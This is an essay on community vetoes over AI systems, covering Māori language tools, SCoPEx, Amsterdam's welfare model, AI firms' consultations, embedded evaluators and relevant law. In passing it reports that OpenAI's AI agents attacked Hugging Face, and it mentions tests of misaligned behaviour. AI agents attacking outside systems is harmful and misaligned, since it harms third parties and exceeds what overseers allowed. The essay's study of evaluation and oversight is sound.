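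Te Hiku acknowledges that communities that fear exploitation may restrict their knowledge so tightly that their own members can't learn it. About 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the far north, so an archive open only to in-person visitors would exclude most of them. Te Hiku instead put its broadcasts and interviews on its own website, where members can listen while the station keeps control of the platform.

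The licence is much weaker against developers who don't need Te Hiku. ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent standard Māori. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, told IEEE Spectrum that overseas companies had scraped the data for this without asking Māori. Even when a developer has accepted the licence, Te Hiku would have to discover a breach and pay to pursue it. It has more leverage over uses that need long, well-transcribed recordings of northern native speakers, which are hard to find elsewhere.

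Te Hiku's authority comes from the five tribes, whose trustees and elders guide the work, so it is strongest in the far north. Other tribes have their own dialects and may want their own tools.

### The Waikato-Maniapoto voice

Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng set out to make such a tool. Their project's abstract, in the University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, describes the synthetic voice Te Hiku produced as high-quality but distinctly northern in dialect. It raises the question of what would happen if the tribes of Waikato or Maniapoto, farther south, wanted their own voice.

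Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher, agreed to be that voice and was paid for the work. She read passages from books, then a list of sentences and rare words from Keegan's brother, a Māori linguist. After cleaning, the recordings came to 7 hours and 45 minutes. Eng compared three open-source text-to-speech systems and chose Piper, which had the best results and can run offline on a local computer. This matters for control because whoever takes over the voice won't have to send text to an outside company.

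The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. This rate normally shows how accurately a listener or a program can transcribe synthetic speech, so it measures clarity, not whether the speech sounds like Waikato. The researchers also had a professional Māori language evaluator rate the voice's naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness. They played human and synthetic recordings to 68 fluent speakers and asked which was which. The listeners were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They would get the same score if they could tell in 30% of cases and guessed in the rest. Some of them were Katipa's relatives, which makes the result more impressive.

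Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because her ancestors handed it down to her and her role is to protect it for her descendants. Keegan hasn't released the model publicly, and IEEE Spectrum reported in May 2026 that he was discussing it with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. "Guardianship of this needs to sit with them," he said, rather than with the university.

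The project's funding made this easier. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), Google offered Keegan an unrestricted gift for "protocols for responsible Māori language technologies", and Keegan says that Google attached no conditions and claimed no ownership. A company that had paid for a product would probably have expected a release date.

Even so, the talks may be slowing the voice's release. In September 2025 the university expected it to be ready in a couple of months. In February 2026, Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* said it was still in testing but nearing public release. By May it was ready for use, and the question was who should hold it. Keegan hasn't said that the talks caused the delay, and further testing could explain some of it.

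Unlike the residents of Nantucket, the tribes gained their role after the technology had been built. Keegan belongs to Waikato-Maniapoto, and speakers of the language took part throughout, but the discussions about guardianship began to matter once there was a voice to hand over. The tribes can still decide who uses the voice, for what, and whether to release it to the public, but they can't easily change the choice of speaker, the recordings or the sentences. Before taking responsibility for the voice, they could ask for another test, such as having elders judge whether it sounds like their own district.

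The three tribes are guardians of a single voice, so if two wanted to offer it to schools and the third refused, they would need a rule for settling the matter. Catalyst IT has donated web hosting and computing power for a year, after which the tribes will have to pay or find another sponsor. Keegan hopes that other tribes will copy the method and eventually build their own language models, which would cost far more to run.

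### The balloon that never flew in Sweden

People who object to a pilot but can't veto it sometimes stop it by persuading someone who can. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was meant to study solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The researchers wanted to eventually release up to a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometers up and measure how it behaved. Their first flight, planned for June 2021 from the Swedish Space Corporation's site near Kiruna, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything.

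Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and northwestern Russia. On February 24, 2021, the Saami Council, a federation of Saami organizations, joined three Swedish environmental groups in a letter asking for the flight to be canceled. They objected that the project had reached an agreement to fly without first talking to the Saami or to Swedish authorities and civil society. They also opposed solar geoengineering itself, which they considered dangerous and said could weaken the effort to cut emissions.

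The Saami Council had no legal power over the flight. Harvard had set up an advisory committee for the project, but its members came from the United States and it could only make recommendations. At the end of March, the committee recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. The balloon could not fly without a launch site, so the corporation effectively had a veto. The tenofovir trial in Cambodia had ended similarly, after protesters persuaded the prime minister to stop it.

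Opponents of the equipment test objected mainly to where the research would lead. Supporters argued that they were blocking a harmless experiment, which was true of the flight itself, since it carried roughly the risks of any scientific balloon flight. But no safety test could have settled the objection, just as no accuracy test could have satisfied the Catholics who didn't want a chatbot dressed as a priest. A community that may object only to harms from the pilot itself has to stay silent at the stage when objecting is easiest, while one that may object to anything the pilot might lead to can stop research that would have shown whether its fears were justified.

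Harvard announced in March 2024 that the experiment would not go ahead. The Saami Council's opposition was probably not the only reason, since the project had also faced years of controversy and delay in the United States. The Council's clearest effect was on the Swedish flight. Earlier consultation might have led to a different site or an agreement, but it might equally have led to the same refusal a year sooner.

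### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam ignored an advisory body's objections and piloted Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that investigators should check for possible errors or fraud. The city then stopped because of the pilot's results. It had hoped the model would be fairer and more accurate than caseworkers' judgment. It chose a model whose workings people could inspect, left out characteristics such as nationality and hired outside experts to review it. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025.

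The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project. Its members had reason to be wary, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from immigrant families, of childcare benefit fraud. But the council could only advise, and the city went ahead.

Before the pilot, the developers found that the model wrongly flagged people with non-Dutch backgrounds more often than others, and they adjusted the training data to reduce the difference. In the 2023 pilot, which covered about 1,600 real applications, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding problems. The city dropped the model that November.

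An opponent of community vetoes could reasonably cite this pilot as a success. The developer measured the right things and accepted a disappointing result, which many institutions fail to do. A veto would have kept the city from learning that its correction for bias didn't last in real use, a finding that should interest other cities considering such a model.

But applicants bore the risk of gaining that knowledge. People who need welfare can't easily apply elsewhere, and some may have been investigated because of a model their representatives had opposed. The city dropped Smart Check because it performed badly, so the outcome didn't fully vindicate the council. An objection to treating applicants as suspects would apply to an accurate model too. If the council had helped design the pilot, it could have asked the city to run the model alongside caseworkers without letting its scores affect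 anyone. That would have produced much of the same evidence at less risk to applicants.

### What five cases can show

| Case | Power on paper | When the community gained it | What it changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice Against Ticks | A veto promised by the researchers | Before laboratory work | Target of the immunity, source of the DNA, no gene drive | No release or field trial yet |
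| Te Hiku Media | Ownership of the station and guardianship of the data | Before the speech tools existed | Purpose, access and permitted uses | Tools in use under the licence |
| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | Guardianship offered to three tribes, terms under discussion | Mostly after the voice was built | Public release on hold | Unreleased in May 2026 |
| SCoPEx | None | Never | The Swedish flight | Canceled in 2021, project ended in 2024 |
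| Smart Check | Advice only | Before the pilot | Not the decision to run the pilot | Dropped in 2023 after poor results |

In the table, communities that held power early seem to have changed a project's design, while those that held it late changed only the release. This pattern is plausible, and the mouse project is a good example of it, but five cases can't establish it, especially since the projects differ in almost everything else, including the technology, the country, the money at stake and the developers' attitude. In all three cases where a community held real power, the people in charge wanted it to. Esvelt offered to drop the project, Keegan sought out guardians, and Te Hiku was part of the community from the start. These cases don't show how a veto would work against a company that had investors and a launch date and disagreed with the community.

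There is even less evidence about the final decision. Nantucket hasn't voted on a release, and there is no reported decision from the three tribes. Only Te Hiku regularly decides on real uses, and it hasn't published a count of the requests it refused. So we can't learn from these cases how often communities say no, whether their refusals are wise, or whether developers would keep their promises.

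Looking for more cases wouldn't easily fix this, because unreported cases probably differ from reported ones. If a tribal council turns a developer down at the first meeting, there is no pilot to describe, and neither side has much reason to announce the refusal. Such successful refusals would count in favor of a veto. Failures that would count against a veto also go unreported, as when a project runs out of money while it waits for a committee, or a few leaders approve a tool that members then dislike. Nobody knows whether the unreported refusals outnumber the unreported failures. Most of the information about the projects with shared power also came from the people who ran them, while outside journalists investigated Smart Check, so its faults are better documented.

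None of the five systems is a conversational advisor. The mice would carry one added trait, the Waikato voice reads out the text it is given, and Smart Check produced a score. In each case, a community can understand fairly completely what it is approving. This is harder with a chatbot, because it can produce an unlimited range of answers and the firm behind it can replace its model overnight. The MIT team thinks it could reverse a release on an island by trapping mice and bringing back wild ones, but that would take far more work than switching off a chatbot. A veto before release is therefore more important for the mice than for most advisors, for which the power to order a shutdown may matter more than a veto.

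## What AI developers let outside communities decide

As far as anyone has reported, no large AI company has given an outside community a veto over a release. Anthropic has asked religious thinkers for advice, and Google has named a guardian for some of its Māori language data. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let technical evaluators into their offices, on much more detailed terms than in either of those cases.

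### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

In late March 2026, about 15 Christian leaders spent two days with Anthropic discussing how its chatbot Claude should behave. They came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. Topics ranged from how Claude should answer grieving users to whether an AI could be a "child of God". The Cosmos Institute essay *Raising Claude Forgetting Us* adds the question of whether a model threatened with shutdown is a tool about to be switched off or a creature facing death.

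Anthropic chose the guests for its March summit. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Greg Cootsona, who runs the advisory group AI and Faith, was invited by email, and Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, through a friend of a friend. They seem to have attended as individuals rather than as church delegates. Green told Business Report (2026) that the summit was the first of a planned series. An April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants, and by May Anthropic had talked with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026).

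Participants said the March meetings were meant to help refine Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses in training the model. Anthropic had published the current version in January, so they were commenting on an existing text. *Claude's constitution* acknowledges contributors "at Anthropic and beyond" but names Askell, who works at Anthropic, as the main author.

It is hard to tell what the meetings changed. Green recalled that participants wondered what would happen to the information, and Scientific American mentions no passage of the constitution that Anthropic rewrote because of them. The most specific result comes from Anthropic's May statement, which describes an experiment in which building a tool into Claude's decision-making markedly reduced misaligned behavior (behavior its developers don't want) in several internal tests. That may be a real improvement, but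 Anthropic ran the tests itself, and a Sikh participant can't judge from a lower rate of misaligned behavior whether Claude explains Sikhism properly.

*Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, reports that some guests at first suspected Anthropic of looking for political allies in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Green came away convinced that the company was sincere, and rejected the charge of "ethics washing". Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubted it was worth trying to judge executives' sincerity and suggested looking at their actions and incentives instead. That seems the better approach here, because a company can be sincere and still ignore everything its guests tell it.

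These meetings were consultation by the definitions used so far, and they were about Claude's values rather than its tests. They still matter for specialized advisors because an advisor built on Claude inherits much of Claude's behavior. If Anthropic changed how Claude talks about grief after hearing from a rabbi and a priest, a Buddhist advisor running on Claude could change too, even if no Buddhist had agreed to it.

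AI and Faith is also preparing teaching materials about AI for evangelical churches and mosques on the US West Coast (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*, 2025). The project is meant to help congregations take part in public debate about AI, but it doesn't include a role for them in testing models.

### Google and the Māori Language Commission

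Google built a synthetic voice for Maps in New Zealand that speaks English with a local accent and pronounces Māori place names. Experts from Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, helped with the pronunciation, according to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*. The Commission is the first guardian of the Māori lexicon. In the long term, Google plans to set up a group of custodians so that Māori academics, researchers and communities can use the data and benefit from it.

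If the Commission, as guardian, can refuse requests for the lexicon, it has a veto over reuse of the data, which is more control than Anthropic's guests had. But Google announced guardianship of the lexicon, not of the voice, and didn't mention any right to hold back a release. If a later version of the voice mispronounced "Whangārei", the Commission could complain, but nothing Google has announced would let it keep the old version in use.

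The Commission is a government body with expertise and a public mandate, but a minister appoints its board, so it doesn't represent the tribes. This matters because pronunciation varies, as with the northern *h* for *wh*, and a national lexicon must pick one version or record several. The planned custodians could give tribes a say in such choices, depending on who appoints the custodians.

### Earlier experiments with public input

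*Going public* (Groves et al., 2023) reports on interviews with 12 industry practitioners and outside experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees generally thought participation would help make AI good for society. They also described it as expensive, scattered among separate teams and at risk of exploiting participants, and said companies had little reason to be open about it. The labs' efforts were piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each obstacle was, and people who agree to discuss participation are probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues.

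Another obstacle was the lack of a clear context. Groves and colleagues conclude that participation works only if everyone understands where a system will be used, which is difficult with a general model that can write both a sermon and a tax return. A specialized advisor has a much clearer context, so its developer is less able to use this excuse.

Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, went further by asking about 1,000 US adults what rules an AI should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. They used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote and finds statements that all the groups support. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution. It overlapped with Anthropic's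 own by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and a similar one on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories. This is evidence that public rules needn't make a model worse. However, the researchers chose the sample and the tests, and they removed some statements, merged others and reworded them for training.

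Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of adopting the public's, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic input. In 2025, it asked about 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, then changed some of its published rules where people's answers differed from them. At both companies, the public influenced the rules, but staff decided which suggestions to adopt. None of these exercises gave the public a role in deciding whether a model was ready for release.

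### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss, Awomolo and Forlano gave this kind of criticism a name, "participation-washing", in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first presented in 2020. They use the term for involving people to make a system look fairer or more legitimate than it is. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or correct a chatbot's answers are doing work, often without pay or even without knowing it. Consultation is limited to one stage of a project, while participation as justice requires longer relationships in which people who usually have little influence gain some power.

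Not every consultation is participation-washing. If Anthropic calls its meetings "dialogues" and promises nothing more, it hasn't misled anyone about who decides. If it advertised Claude as approved by religious leaders because 15 of them once visited the office, that would be participation-washing. The harder cases lie in between, such as a launch announcement that thanks a community partner without mentioning that the partner had asked for a delay.

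A developer could partly answer the charge by publishing what each group recommended and what the developer did in response, as the UNAIDS guidelines ask medical researchers to do. Readers could then see how often the groups' advice made a difference, though publishing it wouldn't give the groups any power.

### Why developers keep the decision

Secrecy is the reason developers give most openly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. These concerns are a good reason to restrict access to the inner workings of a new general model, but a much weaker reason to keep a Catholic panel from testing a Catholic chatbot. The panel mainly needs to read the answers, which users will see after release anyway,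 and know which documents they came from.

A developer that waits for a committee may also lose customers to one that doesn't, and the version under review may be out of date by the time the committee votes. Developers can reduce the delay by agreeing on the test questions early and rerunning them on each version, but human judges still need time to read the answers.

Liability is a less obvious reason. When Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, it wrote that their safety "remains our responsibility" (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). A company that will have to answer for any harm understandably wants the last word. But this mostly supports keeping the power to refuse a release, and under a community veto the developer could still hold back a system that the community liked. A veto could cost the developer money, for instance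 if it had promised a hospital a chatbot by a certain date, though the contract could allow for a veto.

Developers may also not know whom to ask. This is a serious difficulty for a general model used by hundreds of millions of people, and one result is that developers invite friends of friends. The difficulty is often much smaller for a tool in one tribe's language, because the tribe may have a government that developers can ask.

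### What embedded evaluators may see, publish and block

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI made its promise after revelations about how its AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. These evaluators are technical specialists who look for dangerous behavior and weak safeguards, so they don't represent a community. Their terms are still a useful comparison because they offer the most access to unreleased systems that developers have recently agreed to give outsiders.

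Anthropic began by giving internal access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how the models are built. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls into these categories.

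OpenAI chose four groups for its first phase of embedded assessments: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and that the arrangement is "not comparable" to an employee's access. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assessment by a team of six.

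| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
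| May explain the limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to stop a release | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Critics said that OpenAI had fallen short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

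Redactions can matter a lot even when the evaluator controls its conclusions. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered an earlier exercise with four companies, reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

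Funding varies as well. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies and refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and desks. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic does pay Accenture, though Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

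### Whether the same terms would suit a community

A community body could borrow several of these terms. The most valuable is probably Transluce's right to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. A tribal council with that right could tell its members that the developer had withheld the pilot's error reports. Transluce can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. A small firm may have no such committee, but it could name an outside arbitrator.

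OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The same right would work badly for a patients' panel, because a developer could use it to reject its most persistent critic. The developer could reasonably require panel members to protect users' private conversations, but the patients should choose the panel.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be even worse. A community deciding on a release is judging an unreleased system, so its representatives couldn't show members the failures they had found until it was too late to object. Heavy redactions would cause a similar problem. Other experts may accept METR's conclusions because of its record, but a council asks a lot of its members if it wants them to trust a chatbot based on evidence they can't see.

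A community body may also need to redact some of its own material, such as test questions that draw on restricted stories. None of the evaluators' terms described here covers this, presumably because METR's own material contains no sacred knowledge.

In other respects a community needs less than METR does. It doesn't need raw training data or early versions of the model, but it does need the version the developer intends to release, complete answers, a list of the sources and notice of later changes. Its judges also need to be paid for their time. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, and a small part of that would pay for many community judges. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, but those plans concern technical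 evaluators.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't give affected communities a say before release. It addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Dieting advice from a chatbot like Tessa would fall well outside its scope, and it wouldn't cover a small company that builds an advisor on someone else's model. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect only in January 2027. The voluntary White House accord that Anthropic signed in September 2026 includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge doesn't mention communities.

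Under the EU AI Act, before a public body first uses certain high-risk systems, including those that help decide on welfare benefits, it must assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights and identify the groups at risk. The Act's nonbinding preamble suggests involving representatives of those groups where appropriate. Under these rules, Amsterdam would have had to do this assessment for Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, but could still have overruled the Participation Council. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like Smart Check.

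The Act also regulates trials of high-risk systems in real-world conditions. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and a regulator has to approve the plan. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The power to refuse therefore belongs to individuals and the regulator. Most religious and language advisors aren't on the high-risk list, so their developers mainly have to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. An eating-disorder chatbot could count as a medical device, in which case an outside body may have to certify it, but patients still wouldn't have a vote.

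Employees in Germany have a power much closer to a veto. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which the staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The right covers an employer's use of a system, not a developer's release of it, and applies only where monitoring is possible. In January 2024, a Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there.

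## The arguments for and against a community veto

Few laws let a community stop an AI system, so defenders of a veto rely mainly on moral arguments. They appeal to self-determination, harm that individuals can't refuse on their own, knowledge that only community members have, and trust. A developer could accept much of what they say and still owe the community only a share in designing the tests.

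### Self-determination

1. A people has the right to decide its own affairs.
2. An advisor that speaks for a people, or draws on its knowledge, is one of those affairs.
3. The right to decide includes the right to refuse what others propose.
4. The people may therefore refuse the advisor.

Indigenous organizations and UN experts hold this view. The Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs, in *Self-determination & Free, Prior and Informed Consent* (2021), bases consent on a right that Indigenous peoples have "no less than any other peoples or Nations". According to ICT's *Indigenous leaders at UNPFII underscore the need for genuine consent*, the UN special rapporteur Albert Barume sees consent as a remedy for the generations-old injustice of other people making decisions for Indigenous people.

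Premise 1 limits who can use the argument. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) proposes that disability communities borrow Indigenous ideas of sovereignty to claim "definitional authority" over technology. With that authority, blind people could decide what counts as a good description of a picture, which would give them a part in the test. It's much less clear that they could keep a product from a blind person who wants it, because blind people have no government that could decide for all of them.

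Premise 2 is true of only some advisors. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples describes a sliding scale: the more a project affects a people's rights, the stronger that people's claim to be asked. The people's own view is the starting point for judging the effect. The Mechanism's list of projects that require consent includes commercial uses of cultural heritage, such as traditional knowledge. A paid language course trained on a tribe's recordings fits that description, but a general chatbot whose training data includes a few web pages about the tribe doesn't.

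The right to refuse in premise 3 seems to follow from any real right to decide. As the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives points out, nobody accuses a person who declines a sexual advance of using a veto. But Steel thinks that researchers get a community's permission by obeying a democratic state's laws, and so would say that the people have already decided. Steel accepts that some states can't represent some groups, but wants to keep the exceptions rare. Nearly every policy affects marginalized people, so if poor representation canceled a state's authority over research, it would also cancel the state's authority over taxes and food safety.

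That is a good answer to a group that the state represents badly, but a weaker one to a people that never accepted the state as its only government. A tribal council can agree that the state may inspect restaurants on its land and still deny that the state may license the use of the tribe's stories.

This argument supports a veto, though not an absolute one. The Expert Mechanism allows states to limit some rights in exceptional cases, but the state has to prove that the limit is necessary and proportionate. It quotes the legal scholar James Anaya, who rules out "mere commercial purpose" as a justification. A state therefore couldn't override a community's refusal just because a developer expected the advisor to sell well.

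### Harm that members can't refuse individually

1. An advisor can harm members of a community who never use it.
2. Those members can't refuse the harm one by one.
3. People who can't refuse a harm individually are entitled to refuse it together.
4. The community may therefore stop the advisor.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Experts interviewed for *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* said that findings can reinforce a stereotype about a group even if nobody can identify the participants. In *R-Words* (2014), Tuck and Yang object that asking individuals for permission treats "collective wisdom as individual property to be signed away". For example, an elder who lets a firm record a family story has agreed on behalf of relatives the firm never asked.

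Premise 3 is the weak one. *Participatory AI* (2025) accepts a very broad version of it, holding that those affected by a technology should control it and be able to refuse it. Steel's example of the driver and the neighbor shows why each affected person can't have that power. In research, it would let a single objection end a study.

Giving the right to the community as a whole avoids that problem but raises another. Steel quotes Neuhaus, who wants communities to authorize releases of genetically modified animals because the animals will turn up in their backyards and playgrounds. Steel objects that this reasoning sets no natural limit on who should have a say. For example, a French trial tested an antibiotic for preventing sexually transmitted infections in gay men. The trial could affect gay men who took no part, which seems a reason to ask gay men in general. But antibiotic resistance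 can spread to anyone who is sexually active, so by the same reasoning the rest of France should have a say too.

The harm from some advisors stays mostly within one community. If a Māori language tutor teaches bad grammar, for example, the loss falls mostly on Māori. The harm from an advisor for landlords spreads across tenants, applicants and their families, who don't form one community. Unstructured groups also have no way to refuse anything together. Predicter's *Genetic Research* (2008) summarizes an article by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who gives Italian Americans as an example of such a group.

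Even where all three premises hold, they show only that someone should be able to stop a harmful advisor. A clinical regulator could stop a harmful dieting advisor, using a list of dangerous answers that patients helped to write. The community itself needs that power when the harm is serious, falls mainly on its members and depends on their own standards, as when a chatbot retells a sacred story for entertainment.

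### Knowledge that only members have

1. Members know things about their tradition, and about how advice can hurt them, that developers don't.
2. A test made without that knowledge will miss serious faults.
3. The knowledge will affect the decision only if members can refuse the release.
4. Members should therefore have a veto.

Te Hiku Media's test of spoken Māori and Sharon Maxwell's assessment of the Tessa chatbot support the first two premises. Zhao and colleagues add that standard measures of bias can fail to reflect how an Indigenous community defines bias, and that models leave out the ʻokina, a Hawaiian consonant that changes a word's meaning.

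Premise 3 doesn't follow from the other two. Under co-design, members write the questions, score the answers and see the results, so the test uses their knowledge no matter who makes the final decision. The ethicist Bridget Pratt, whose view Steel discusses, argues partly from communities' knowledge that they should share decisions in every phase of public health research.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that the people whom military AI harms most should have a veto over it, partly because they know how armies use these systems and what damage results. But an independent inspector who listened to them could use this knowledge just as well. The paper's other reason, that excluding these people is unjust, is a stronger argument for the veto.

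In *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change* (2023), the Harvard philosopher Risse accepts the argument from knowledge but rejects a veto. He discusses the university's canceled balloon flight over Saami land. In June 2021 the Saami Council, with 35 Indigenous groups as co-signers, asked Harvard to end the project altogether. Risse thinks decision makers have a duty to take Indigenous views of nature seriously. He argues that because future generations can't take part in the debate, it should at least include the whole range of human experience, especially traditions that contradict the culture that caused the crisis. Yet he concludes that Harvard should tell the Council it respectfully disagrees and find another site. These positions are consistent, because people with good general judgment are entitled to a hearing but can still be wrong about a particular flight.

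A defender could repair premise 3 by adding that developers have money at stake and will ignore bad news unless somebody can stop them. That is often true, but a binding pass mark would deal with this incentive problem. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends something close to this for high-risk systems, giving affected groups authority over evaluation priorities and "deployment thresholds". The members would help set the threshold in advance, and a system that missed it would stay unreleased, with no separate vote needed.

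Knowledge that members may not disclose is an exception, and here the argument does support a narrow veto. If elders see that a chatbot combines two stories that only initiated people may hear together, they can't write a test question about it without revealing the fault to the developer. They can only refuse without giving the reason.

### Trust

1. Communities that outsiders have exploited have good reason to distrust developers.
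2. An advisor can't do much good without the community's trust.
3. A power to refuse makes trust reasonable, and consultation doesn't.
4. Developers should therefore grant a veto.

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher whom Risse quotes, states the first premise well. He says that anyone who asks Indigenous peoples to trust outsiders once more has to give direct reasons for trusting them this time and address why the distrust arose.

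Some evidence also supports the claim that consultation fails to earn trust. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) analyzes official documents about a screening tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses in child welfare cases. The county reported that community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. In those documents, the "community" was largely organizations that provide services. The documents don't show that the designers considered concerns affected families had raised with researchers, and the process had no place for objections to having such a tool at all. The UN Expert Mechanism gives an example from Norway, where the Supreme Court cited the Sámi Parliament's participation in support of a decision to which the parliament hadn't consented. The experts worry that such rulings discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part, since attending a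 meeting can then count against them.

Premise 2 is doubtful as a claim about users. QuranGPT was popular from the start, although its users had no way of knowing who had tested it. The premise is much more plausible as a claim about people who supply recordings or judge answers, because they can refuse to take part.

Nobody has good data on whether a veto creates trust. Steel cites a review of earlier reviews which found that studies of community engagement were methodologically weak and relied mostly on participants' own accounts. Other commitments might also create trust, such as keeping the data on the community's own server or paying a penalty for breaking an agreement. The argument therefore gives a developer who needs a community's cooperation a practical reason to offer a veto, but it doesn't show that the community has a right to one.

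### Free inquiry

Nobody needs the Vatican's permission to write a book about Catholicism, even a hostile or mistaken one. Lincoln (1996) argues in *Theses on Method* that scholars of religion shouldn't seek such permission, because "Reverence is a religious, and not a scholarly virtue." In his view, historians who let believers define the terms in which others will understand them stop being historians and become, perhaps, friends or cheerleaders. The same objection would apply to requiring bishops to approve a chatbot's answers about the history of the papacy.

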